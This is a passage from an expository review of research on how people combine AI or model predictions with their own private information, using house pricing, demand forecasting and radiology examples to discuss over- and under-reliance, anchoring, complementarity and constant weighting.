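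*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes this argument with two identical loan applications. The AI gives the same advice on both, but only one borrower defaults. The paper recommends calling reliance appropriate when a person accepts advice from an AI they could expect to outperform them. That expectation can be based on the AI's past record, the details of the case, or the kind of mistakes the AI usually makes. In the house example, the relevant detail is the kitchen.

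Counting outcomes can even make under-reliance look like over-reliance. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. The person can't tell which 70, and follows the AI in 80 cases picked at random. On average, they will follow it wrongly 24 times and reject it wrongly 14 times. Most of their mistakes look like over-reliance, yet they would have got 70 cases right instead of 62 by following the AI every time.

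*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to this contradiction in published experiments. It compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information, and divides their shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. This is an improvement because the two faults need different remedies. But the rational decision-maker must choose one of the two recommendations, which for the house with the kitchen means $360,000 or $400,000. The method would need to allow a wider range of choices before anyone could use it to judge price adjustments.

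### Different reasons for the same adjustment

If a model predicts a price of $400,000 for a house and a person settles on $390,000, the person may have seen something that lowers the price. They may also have lost trust in the model after it missed badly on an earlier house, or be attached to their own first guess of $360,000. The final figure is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show the reason for the adjustment.

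Experimenters separate these causes by changing one thing and holding the others fixed. An adjustment based on private information should change when the basement or the kitchen changes. Distrust should grow after the person has seen the model err, whatever the house is like. If the person prefers advice from one source, the same number should affect the estimate differently when it is labeled as coming from a different source. If an uninformative number moves the estimate, the cause is anchoring.

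*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) varied what people had seen of a statistical model's record. In the first of its five studies, 361 people predicted how well past business students had done, using eight facts from each student's application. The model used the same facts, so nobody had private information. Before the main task, one group saw the results of 15 of the model's forecasts, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

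The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in all five studies. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the task about students, and 90–97% larger in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Those who had seen both human and model forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it do better. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves.

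Participants made an all-or-nothing choice, so the results don't show how far they would have adjusted a forecast. The results do show that people can reject a better model even when they have no private information to justify it. Some may have thought they had an advantage anyway, since participants rated people as better than the model at finding underappreciated candidates.

Seeing errors could be more useful with houses. If a model keeps underpricing homes with new kitchens, a person may conclude that the model is bad or realize that it has no data on kitchens. In the regression above, the first response would lower b and the second would bring c closer to its correct value, but weight on advice could fall in both cases.

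Logg and colleagues varied only the stated source of the advice. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, were given the figure of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Those who thought the figure came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, against 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. The gap was similar when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the last of these results, and on average the researchers expected the opposite. Rebholz (2023), using regression weights, also found that laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than human advice, while experts made no distinction and gave both kinds less weight.

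The two findings are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who had seen a model err with people who had not. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who hadn't seen the model err chose the algorithm more often than the human forecaster. People can also prefer algorithms to other people and still rely on them too little. The 163-pound estimate was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the true weight was 164 pounds. Nearly everyone would have done best to adopt the estimate outright, so even the group that "appreciated" the algorithm gave it less than half the weight it deserved.

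### Heavy reliance on weak advice

In an experiment by Hanaki and colleagues, people relied much more on advice that was worth much less. The researchers showed 311 students in Osaka twelve-month price charts of unnamed American stocks and asked them to forecast the price 30 days later. Participants could then bid for advice before forecasting the same stocks again. Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, or the average forecast of 233 students. Participants made their first bids without knowing how accurate the advice had been.

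People who got advice from the algorithm or the analysts gave it an average weight of about 0.8, while those who got advice from students gave it 0.57. The algorithm's advice was the least accurate of the three. Forecasts scored up to 20 points each, and people who received the algorithm's advice improved by 0.07 points, compared with 1.21 for those advised by students. People in the algorithm group improved by 0.50 points on the stocks for which they got no advice.

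Nobody had private information in this experiment either. A weight of 0.45 was far too low for the guess from the photograph, and 0.8 was probably too high for the stock-picking algorithm. Judging either weight requires knowing how good the advice was, and the participants knew little about it beyond its description.

### Whether following the model is anchoring

Anchoring means starting from a number and adjusting away from it, often by too little. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and people who saw 65 estimated 45%. The estimates were 20 points apart, about 36% of the 55-point gap between the wheel numbers. That share is almost the same as in the Korean pension experiment, where the advice came from an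 AI that had data on the products.

Schreiner (2024) notes in *Time for an update* that researchers can apply the same measure of influence to unrelated anchors and to the output of algorithms. The size of the influence therefore can't show whether someone was irrational. It is a mistake to move an estimate 36% of the way towards a number spun on a wheel, but the same adjustment towards a good price model's prediction may be too small.

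Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects to calling both of these anchoring bias. He examines a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people predicted whether students would pass a class. In its second experiment, participants could see data on study hours, social hours and educational support that the AI did not have. The researchers told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was only about 60% accurate on the main task. When the AI was wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people without it, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias.

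Collins replies that participants could have avoided this only by ignoring the AI completely, which would have been strange after they were told it was right 85% of the time. The same people did better than the unaided group when the AI was right. He suggests treating the AI's estimate as a prior, a starting belief that people should revise as they learn more.

He also thinks people stray too far from a model more often than they stay too close to it. He reanalysed a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues in which some participants could alter a model's forecasts. Those who could move each forecast by up to ten points did about as well as the unaltered model, but those who could change ten forecasts by any amount did worse.

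Collins is right that following an informative estimate isn't a bias in itself. Someone who has no information beyond the model's and raises their estimate from $360,000 to the model's $400,000 has learned from the prediction. But his argument doesn't rule out a narrower kind of anchoring, in which the prediction makes people use their private information less than they otherwise would. Suppose someone sees the renovated kitchen and adds only $10,000 to the model's $400,000. They may be anchored, or they may doubt that the kitchen is worth more.

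An experimenter could distinguish these by having one group price houses with the model's prediction and another without it, then comparing how much each group adds for a renovated kitchen. The model has no data on kitchens, so seeing its prediction gives people no reason to value a kitchen differently. If people add $30,000 when they work alone and $10,000 when they see the prediction, the $20,000 difference is a bias.

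## When people see a photograph and the model does not

The photograph experiment by Hemmer and colleagues comes close to this comparison. Everyone priced each house before and after seeing the model's prediction, but only one group had photographs. The results therefore show how much the photographs helped people before they saw the prediction and how much they helped afterward.

Hemmer and colleagues used a public set of 15,474 house listings from Southern California, priced from $195,000 to $2,000,000. They trained their random forest on 80% of the listings, using only the five recorded facts about each house. They then randomly drew 15 detached family houses, each with a photograph of the outside, from the other 20%. They recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for studies, and randomly assigned 60 to each group.

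They then removed anyone who had entered a price above $2,000,000, along with statistical outliers. The group without photographs lost 7 people, leaving 53, and the group with photographs lost 12, leaving 48. The removals make the groups slightly less comparable, because they were unequal and depended partly on the prices people had entered.

Hemmer and colleagues first reported the results in 2022. Their 2025 article reports on the same 101 participants, with the same average errors, and adds a closer analysis of where the gains came from.

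| Mean absolute error | Without photographs | With photographs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 | $50,772 |
| Person with model | $160,095 | $148,009 | $12,086 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 | |

The photographs reduced people's error by 20% when they worked alone, but by only 7.5% when they had the model's prediction. Both differences are statistically significant, so other participants would probably show the same pattern with these 15 houses. The pattern is less certain to hold for other houses. The model's average error on the 15 was typical of its error on the whole test set, but the photographs of these houses may have been unusually informative or uninformative.

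### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means that a person and a model together have a smaller average error than either has alone. The group with photographs achieved it. Their final error of $148,009 was 9% below the model's and 26% below their own unaided error. The group without photographs also had a smaller error than the model, but only by $2,985, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

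Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity as the claim that a person with an AI's support can outperform either alone. Hemmer and colleagues note that AI support usually makes people more accurate, but that in the vast majority of studies the person and AI together still do worse than the AI alone.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a related limit for yes-or-no questions. Suppose two parties each give well-calibrated probabilities, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, and a fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities into a yes or a no. Unless the rule practically always follows the same party, it will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two. They find one arrangement with a guarantee, in which one party corrects only the other's obvious errors. The theorem doesn't cover prices, but the arrangement would suit a person with a photograph, who could leave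 most predictions alone and adjust one when the photograph shows boarded-up windows.

### Complementarity potential and effect

We can't tell from the average errors whether people gained by trusting their own estimates on the houses where those were better than the model's, or by reaching figures that neither they nor the model had proposed. The 2025 article introduces two measures to separate these sources of gain. Complementarity potential is the most that the person or the model, whichever is more accurate alone, could gain from working with the other. Complementarity effect is the actual gain.

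Hemmer and colleagues explain the measures with 25 questions that each have one right answer. The model gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The model is better overall, and a perfect team would eliminate all 13 of its errors, so the complementarity potential is 13. It has two parts:

- The inherent potential is 8. These are the questions that the model gets wrong and the person gets right, so the team only has to choose the person's answer.
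- The collaborative potential is 5. Both are wrong on these, so the team has to find an answer that neither gave alone.

Suppose the team gets 9 questions wrong. The complementarity effect is 13 minus 9, or 4, which is 31% of the potential. The inherent effect is 3, because the team adopts the person's right answer on only 3 of the 8 questions. The collaborative effect is 1, because the team correctly answers 3 of the 5 questions that the person and the model both got wrong, but gets 2 wrong that the model had right.

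Prices work the same way, with dollars in place of wrong answers. When the model is better overall, each house has:

inherent potential = model's error − person's error (zero if the model is closer)

collaborative potential = the smaller of the two errors

The two parts add up to the model's error. The inherent effect is how much the final estimate closes the gap between the model's error and the person's smaller error. The collaborative effect is the rest. It is positive for a house when the final estimate is more accurate than both the model's prediction and the person's own estimate, and negative when the final estimate is less accurate than the model's prediction.

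These labels can mislead when people have private information. Suppose the house with the renovated kitchen sells for $430,000. The model predicted $400,000 and missed by $30,000, while the person started at $360,000 and missed by $70,000. The inherent potential is zero because the model was closer, so all $30,000 of the potential is collaborative. A person who adds $30,000 to the model's prediction for the kitchen gains all of it. So using private information perfectly counts as collaborative in this case, even though only the person knew about the kitchen.

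Here are the results for the photograph experiment, averaged over houses and participants:

| | Without photographs | With photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Collaborative potential | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Inherent effect | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |
| Total effect | $2,985 | $15,071 |

The photographs raised the inherent potential by $18,975, and people used a larger share of it, 45% with them and 34% without. Hemmer and colleagues point out that people who knew they had extra information might have dismissed the model, but they did not.

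The negative collaborative effects mean that both groups, on balance, lost accuracy by moving away from the model's predictions. The photographs made no significant difference to this loss. On three of the 15 houses, though, the average participant's final estimate was more accurate than both the initial estimate and the prediction, so some people were doing more than choosing between those two figures.

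Nobody could have used all of the inherent potential, because that would require knowing in advance which of the two figures was closer to the listing price. Using 45% of it is therefore better than it may sound. People without photographs had an inherent potential of $42,995, even though the experiment gave them no private information. Some of this came from weighing the public facts differently from the model, and some from luck, since even a poorly informed guess is sometimes closer.

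In the article's second experiment, people used much more of the inherent potential without having any private information. They had to identify objects in 15 distorted images, which the model could also see. Hemmer and colleagues compared an ordinary model with one they had trained to do well on images that people find hard. Both models got 26.7% of the images wrong. People working with the ordinary model used 58% of the inherent potential and got 24.7% wrong. People working with the other model used 89% and got 14.6% wrong. People may have used more of the potential than in the house experiment because someone who recognises a dog can be fairly sure that "airplane" is a mistake. A photograph of a house rarely gives anyone that much confidence about a price.

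### Why the photographs helped less once people had the prediction

The photographs helped people who had the prediction only 24% as much as they helped people working alone. People may have relied too much on the model, noticing something in the photograph but not moving far enough from the model's figure. The photograph and the prediction may also have given people some of the same information. A photograph of a large, well-kept house on a wide street suggests an expensive area to someone who has never heard of Lakewood, but the model could already learn local prices from other houses in the same city. The photograph would then mostly correct a misreading of the public facts, which the prediction also corrects.

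Having less error left to remove does not by itself explain why the photographs helped less once people had the prediction. The squares of independent errors add up, so sources of $40,000 and $30,000 produce a typical (root-mean-square) error of $50,000, and removing the $30,000 source reduces it by $10,000. If the larger source falls to $20,000, the combined error is about $36,100, and removing the $30,000 source reduces it by about $16,100. If the photographs had removed the same independent error in both situations, they should have reduced people's error more once they had the prediction.

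The published averages allow a partial test of overlap. People's unaided error minus the collaborative potential is the average amount by which their estimates were further off than the model's, counting zero for houses where they were closer. This excess was $131,197 without photographs and $99,400 with them. So $31,797 of the $50,772 improvement, or 63%, came from a smaller gap between people's errors and the model's on houses where the model was closer. Anyone with the model's prediction can remove the whole excess by copying it, with or without a photograph.

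The other $18,975 is the increase in inherent potential, which is also how much someone who always picked the closer of the two figures would have gained from the photographs. Even this perfect chooser would have gained far less than people working alone did. Participants gained $12,086, or 64% as much as the perfect chooser.

This calculation favours overlap as the explanation, but participants may also have relied too much on the model. Someone who adds the value of what they see to the prediction can be more accurate than even a perfect chooser, who is limited to picking one of two figures. If the photographs were worth $40,000 a house when used that way, participants missed most of that value.

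Relying less on the model for every house would not necessarily have helped, because it would have increased people's losses along with their gains. Both groups already lost more than $11,000 a house, on balance, by moving away from better predictions. People may also have noticed the right things without knowing how much they affected the price, in which case a small adjustment was sensible.

### Data that could settle the question

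Researchers would first need to know how much useful information the photographs add to the model's five facts. They could train one model on those facts alone and another on the facts and the photographs, then compare their errors on new houses. A drop in error from $163,080 to about $148,000 would mean that participants did about as well as a model with the same information, while a drop to $110,000 would mean that they left much of the useful information in the photographs unused. A model may miss things that people notice, so its improvement would be a low estimate of how much the photographs can improve predictions.

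*MulTaBench* (2026) applies a similar test to 56 datasets that combine tables with text. In about 23% of them, using the table and text together did not reliably beat using the better of the two alone.

The researchers would also need the estimates for each house. Suppose people with a photograph of a house give initial estimates $80,000 higher, on average, than people without it, but final estimates only $20,000 higher. If the photograph raises the benchmark estimate by $60,000, then once people had the prediction, they gave too little weight to what they saw. If it raises the benchmark by $20,000, their final estimates rose by the right amount, and the extra $60,000 in their initial estimates came from details the model already used or that did not affect the price.

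Fifteen houses are too few to show how people adjust a prediction when they have a photograph and the model does not, because a few odd listings could change the result. The researchers would also want houses whose recorded facts are similar but whose photographs differ.

### Models that read photographs

Hossain and colleagues made the comparison between models with and without photographs, using different houses. They had 52,917 Australian property sales from 2021 to 2023, with 29 recorded facts about each property, the text of the listing and about five photographs per property. Their most accurate type of model had these mean absolute errors on a normalised scale:

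| Information given to the model | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Recorded facts | 0.217 |
| Recorded facts and text | 0.110 |
| Recorded facts and photographs | 0.097 |
| Recorded facts, text and photographs | 0.079 |

Adding photographs reduced the error by 0.120 when the model had only the recorded facts, but by 0.031, about 26% as much, when it already had the text. This is close to the 24% in the photograph experiment, even though this comparison involved no people and therefore no over-reliance. The photographs helped less because the text already contained some of the same information. For example, a listing that mentions a renovation already conveys part of what a picture of the new kitchen would show.

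The Australian results also suggest that participants did not get everything they could from the photographs. Photographs more than halved the error of a model that already had 29 facts. The Californian participants had only one exterior photograph of each house, so they should have gained less. But if that photograph could have reduced the five-fact model's error by even a quarter, to about $122,000, participants achieved well under half of the possible gain. Overlap probably explains much of the difference between $50,772 and $12,086, but people probably still missed some useful information in the photographs. It is unknown how much of this was due to over-reliance and how much to the difficulty of judging a house from its front.

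Models have been able to use house photographs for some time. *House price estimation from visual and textual features* (2016) used 535 Californian houses, each with pictures of the front, a bedroom, the kitchen and a bathroom. *A Multi-Modal Deep Learning Based Approach for House Price Prediction* (2024) found that adding text and images reduced the mean absolute error by about 24%. In their experiment, Hemmer and colleagues made the photograph private by withholding it from the model, although other models could already use photographs.

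Reading a photograph is not enough to price a house, however. *GenZ* (Jojic and Jojic, 2025) describes a method that looks for groups of houses whose prices a statistical model has not yet explained. It then asks an AI model what distinguishes the groups and turns the answer into a yes-or-no question about every house. The statistical model learns from the sales data what each answer is worth. The median error was 12% with features found this way in listing data, and 38% when GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model released in 2025, relied on its general knowledge. A person looking at a photograph has a similar problem if they know what makes houses expensive in general but not what local buyers pay for it.

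### What is still private

Giving a model photographs no longer takes much time or money. Hossain and colleagues' system can process a property in under five seconds, and it uses a small, freely available language model to read the text. Replacing that model with larger commercial ones made almost no difference to accuracy. If a model has already used the listing photographs, a person who adds $30,000 for a kitchen visible in them counts the kitchen twice.

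Even noise and the seller's circumstances are sometimes available to a model. Hossain and colleagues' system extracts from a listing whether the location is described as quiet or busy and how urgently the owner wants to sell. It scored an advertisement that began "Urgent Sale!" as urgent. But because listings are advertisements, an agent will mention a quiet street and leave out the neighbour's dog, and an owner who has to move before starting a new job may hide the deadline because it weakens their bargaining position.

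A visitor can smell damp, hear trains through the bedroom wall, or learn from a conversation why the owner is selling. They may also see damage newer than the photographs. This information is likely to stay private longest, because it either never reaches the listing or someone has a reason to leave it out.

A person can know something the model does not even when the fact is in the listing, because the model may fail to pick it up. Hossain and colleagues checked 200 listings and found that their language model had extracted a coherent and useful set of features from 162 of them. It had particular trouble with vague promotional language. Someone who reads that a house has a new roof may therefore know something the model missed, but they can't tell from the predicted price alone whether the model missed it.

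## Whether people change the model's weight from case to case

A new roof can add much more value to one house than to another, and in some cases the model's estimate may already include it. People who average their own estimate with the model's therefore have to give the model's less weight when they know something important and more when they don't.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong hypothesized that people average the model's prediction with their own, using the same weight in every case. They call this naïve advice weighting; a plainer name is constant weighting. If they are right, the same person relies too much on the model when their private information is valuable and too little when it isn't. Telling that person to trust the model more, or less, would improve some of their estimates and worsen others.

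### Predicting demand from two features

To test this, Balakrishnan and colleagues asked 359 people online to predict demand for 20 products. Each product had two features, A and B, and demand followed a formula that participants had to work out from feedback:

demand = 131 + 1.6A + 0.75B + noise

Participants saw features A and B, along with a prediction from an algorithm that used only A, so B was their private information. The researchers did not tell them that the algorithm ignored B. B had a small effect on demand in one condition and a large effect in another. In the mixed condition, its effect was small for some products and large for others.

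A constant weight can work well in the two unmixed conditions. People can give the algorithm's prediction a high weight for every product if B hardly ever matters, or a low weight if B always matters a lot. In the mixed condition, no single weight suits every product.

Two products both have A = 50, and the algorithm predicts 211 for each. The first has B = 100, so its benchmark estimate is 286, and the second has B = 4, so its benchmark estimate is 214. A participant who has noticed that B matters but exaggerates its effect might make initial estimates of 311 for the first product and 171 for the second. The table shows the final estimates that different ways of using the algorithm would produce, with the distance from the benchmark in brackets.

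| Method | B = 100 | B = 4 | Average distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participant alone | 311 (25) | 171 (43) | 34 |
| Algorithm alone | 211 (75) | 211 (3) | 39 |
| Weight of 0.5 on the algorithm | 261 (25) | 191 (23) | 24 |
| Best constant weight (0.25) | 286 (0) | 181 (33) | 16.5 |
| Best weight for each product (0.25 and 1) | 286 (0) | 211 (3) | 1.5 |
| Benchmark estimate | 286 (0) | 214 (0) | 0 |

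Giving equal weight to the participant's and the model's predictions is more accurate on average than using either alone, so the participant might see no reason to stop. But the model's weight should be 0.25 for the first product and 1 for the second, so 0.5 is wrong for both. Lowering the weight to 0.25 for both products removes the error on the first and increases the error on the second.

A person who uses the same weight for every product can do no better than the best constant weight. Someone who can tell when B matters, but still only averages the two predictions, can reach the best weight for each product. To reach the benchmark every time, a person has to add 0.75B to the algorithm's prediction, which doesn't require a weight. Averaging with the best weight for each product gives almost the same result here as adding 0.75B, but the two can differ widely. In the renovated kitchen example,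 even the best possible average of $360,000 and $400,000 was $30,000 too low.

### The same weight for different products

In the mixed condition, the weight participants gave the algorithm did not differ significantly between products where B mattered little and products where it mattered a lot. Their errors were 20–61% higher than those of participants in the unmixed conditions.

Participants' final estimates also fell between their initial estimate and the algorithm's prediction more often than they should have. More than 82% of final estimates fell in that range, but the benchmark did so for fewer than 55% of products. So in at least 27% of cases, a participant chose a figure inside the range when the best answer was outside it. This is evidence that people average the two figures, whatever weights they use.

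The finding about weights is a little less certain, because participants may have shifted their weights slightly in the right direction without the difference being statistically significant. But in the worked example the weight should go from 0.25 to 1, so a shift too small to detect would leave most of the error in place.

### Whether constant weighting is a bias

Participants may have been acting reasonably. As far as they knew, the algorithm might already have used B, in which case a large B was no reason to give its prediction less weight. The feedback did contain a clue, since the algorithm's prediction falls 75 short on average when B is 100. But participants had to notice this in noisy feedback on 20 products while also working out what A was worth. Balakrishnan and colleagues found in a later experiment that people did better once they knew which features the algorithm used, so not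 knowing this probably explains part of the result.

The unmixed groups also had an advantage, because they had 20 products from which to learn one weight, while the mixed group had to learn two from the same number. Some of the extra 20–61% could therefore come from slower learning. But the mixed group saw B at both low and high values, which makes its effect easier to work out than when B is always low. A fairer standard would be a simple statistical procedure that is given the same products in the same order and updates its formula after each one. If it did much better than the participants, the examples contained enough information and people failed to use it.

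People in the unmixed groups may also have been averaging, and so may have missed the benchmark by a good deal. The 20–61% measures only what people lose by using one weight for two kinds of product, not what they lose by averaging in the first place.

The labels "A" and "B" mean nothing, whereas anyone pricing a house already knows that a renovated kitchen is good and damp is bad. Knowing this should make it easier to see when the model needs correcting. But B was given as an exact number, while someone pricing a house may have to judge the quality of a kitchen from a photograph.

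The algorithm was also unusual because its formula treats B as zero, so its predictions are too low whenever B is positive. A model that had learned from past sales would have included B's average effect. Participants could have improved many of the algorithm's predictions just by raising them, without understanding B, but they mostly stayed between the two figures.

### Radiologists and an AI that sees only the X-ray

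Experts who know what their model leaves out might do better. Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists judged how likely a patient was to have a particular abnormality on a chest X-ray, and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

The AI, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used no other information. Only the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This history can change what an X-ray means. For example, a cloudy patch is probably pus if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without a cough it is more likely to be blood, which raises the chance of cancer.

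The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them 50 examples of its output, and made them pass a comprehension test. Each radiologist then worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the history added, with the AI's prediction added, and with both added. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

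The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best combination of a radiologist's judgement with the AI's prediction scored 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' average accuracy, while seeing the history reduced their error by 4%.

Radiologists' probabilities were 18.3% closer to the AI's predictions when they could see those predictions. Seeing them made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

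Having the patient's history made no detectable difference to how far radiologists moved toward the AI. This suggests that they gave the model the same weight regardless of what else they knew, since people with extra information should usually give it less. But the history improved accuracy by only 4%, so even a perfect user might have changed the weight too little for the experiment to detect.

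### Too little weight on evidence they had already counted

To see what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared their judgements of the same patient with and without the AI. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how often an abnormality was present for each combination of the radiologist's unaided judgement and the AI's prediction. This gave them something like a benchmark estimate for each case. They then fitted an equation to the radiologists' final judgements:

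log of final odds = b × AI's evidence + d × log of the radiologist's own odds

Odds are the chance that the abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply the odds. A perfect user has b = 1 and d = 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to their own.

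The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it assumed that radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. So the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also showed correlation neglect.

In an invented case, one patient in ten has the abnormality, and the AI gives a particular patient a 40% chance of having it. Taken alone, that prediction multiplies the odds by six, from 1:9 to 2:3. The radiologist has seen a cloudy patch on the X-ray but puts the chance at 20%, because the patient's history suggests a harmless explanation. If the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence and gives it full weight, their estimate rises to 60%. With the fitted values of b and d, it rises to about 32%.

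Suppose the AI normally gives patients with a patch like this 50%. Its 40% is then slightly reassuring, and the radiologist should go a little below 20%. Instead they go up, because they treat the AI's reading of the same patch as new evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's evidence pointed one way on its own and the other way when combined with the radiologist's. Here is how the AI's predictions changed the radiologists' error, which averaged 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no error, and how they would have changed a perfect user's error.

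| How ignoring the overlap affects the AI's evidence | Share of assessments | Radiologists' change in error | Perfect user's change in error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right direction, not exaggerated | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, exaggerated | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by how common they are, the radiologists' changes add up to about +0.002, which is practically nothing. The perfect user's changes add up to about −0.077, roughly a third of the average error. The AI's predictions were therefore useful, but the radiologists' losses on some patients cancelled out their gains on others.

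These results fit a broader version of what Balakrishnan and colleagues proposed, in which people use one rule for every case and err in different directions depending on the case. They don't confirm constant weighting, because Agarwal and colleagues assumed that b and d were the same in every case and compared different accounts of what radiologists took the AI's evidence to be. Their equation also differs from averaging. In the invented case, a radiologist who started at 40%, the same as the AI, would stay at 40% if they averaged. Under the equation, they would move to about 53%, because they would count the AI's 40% as further evidence that the abnormality was there.

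For the same reason, b = 0.26 doesn't mean that radiologists moved about a quarter of the way to the AI's figure. A move from 20% to 32% when the AI's figure is 40% covers 60% of the distance.

### Differences between radiologists

The weights varied considerably among radiologists, and 48% of the radiologists became more accurate on average with the AI. Experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict who would benefit. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that a realistic idea of one's own accuracy was a better predictor of larger gains.

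This fits with *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a study of fact-checking. It concludes that people respond too little to AI predictions mainly because they overestimate how precise their own information is, and less because they underrate the AI. If the same is true of house prices, telling people how accurate the model is would address only the smaller part of the problem. They would also need to learn how far off their own estimates tend to be.

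### Evidence that the weight does change

Other experiments suggest that people respond differently depending on whether the AI's prediction agrees with their own. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person was to be over 21. They then saw an AI's prediction, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could change their answer.

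People who already felt sure hardly changed their answers when the AI agreed with them, and changed them the most when it contradicted them. People between these two groups changed their answers less than the contradicted group did. The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers had told participants how accurate the AI was.

This is consistent with constant weighting, because people can move further without giving the advice more weight. Suppose someone hears "over 21" and always moves 30% of the way from their own answer to 90%. They move 24 points if they started at 10%, and 6 if they started at 70%. One of the rules that Kovach and colleagues tested works like this, and it predicted people's answers better than an equation like the one Agarwal and colleagues used for radiologists. That equation predicts that people who are nearly certain will change their answers very little,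 even when the AI contradicts them.

Another rule that did well says that people who already agree with the advice keep their estimate, and everyone else moves part of the way to the nearest estimate that agrees with it. Averaged over all participants, people stopped responding to "over 21" once they already thought it about 62% likely. But only 46.7% of participants individually passed the test for such a cut-off. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the rules to one person at a time and let the cut-offs vary, this rule did not predict significantly better than the rule that people move a fixed share of the way.

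The radiologists may not have behaved the same way, since they were experts and saw a probability instead of a short verdict. But the results do suggest that people with private information may wrongly treat agreement with the model as a reason to stop thinking. Someone who has seen the renovated kitchen and still arrives at the model's $400,000 must have undervalued the rest of the house, so the agreement is no reason to keep that estimate.

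For price and demand estimates, the weight people give the AI may also depend on how far its estimate is from their own. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, the single weight on AI advice that best fitted all the forecasts together was 0.65, but the average weight across individual forecasts was 0.38. The single weight mostly reflects cases where the person started far from the advice, so people may have given the AI more weight in those cases, unlike in the earlier studies of distance. The gap between the two weights could also arise if the people whose first guesses were furthest off were the most willing to take advice.

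Even if people change the model's weight depending on how far its prediction is from their own, they may do so for the wrong reason. A large gap can mean that the person has misread the public facts and should move most of the way to the model. It can also mean that they know something important and should stay where they are or move further from the model. In the demand example, the participant's first guess was 100 away from the algorithm when B was 100, and 40 away when B was 4, so they should have given the algorithm less weight when the gap was larger.

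The weight people give a model can also change with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots, and others accepted nearly all.

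The trend could mean that radiologists learned when the AI was right, or that they got used to agreeing with it. Follow-up scans offer some evidence that they had reason to defer to the AI. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. But some of those clots may have dissolved with treatment, and patients who get a second scan may not be typical.

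### Letting one of them decide

If people can't vary the weight, an organisation can decide case by case whether to use the algorithm's estimate or the person's, without combining them. In the demand example, using the algorithm alone when B is 4 and the participant alone when B is 100 gives errors of 3 and 25. Their average is 14, which is lower than the 16.5 average error from the best constant weight.

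Agarwal and colleagues worked out a similar policy for one abnormality, using the AI's prediction to decide who should read each X-ray. If missing the abnormality is serious enough, the best policy gives about half of the cases to the AI alone and the rest to radiologists, most of whom should not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists used the predictions perfectly, they would work together with the AI on far more cases. In the fact-checking study, the best policy did show people the AI's predictions for the uncertain cases, but the benefit over letting them work without the predictions was negligible.

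House prices would be harder to sort this way. Agarwal and colleagues could tell from the AI's own prediction where it was likely to be wrong, but a price model has no data on kitchens, so its predictions can't show which houses are the ones where the kitchen matters. Somebody has to look at the house first, and by then they have the information they need to correct the prediction.

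## Telling people what the model leaves out, and asking only for the correction

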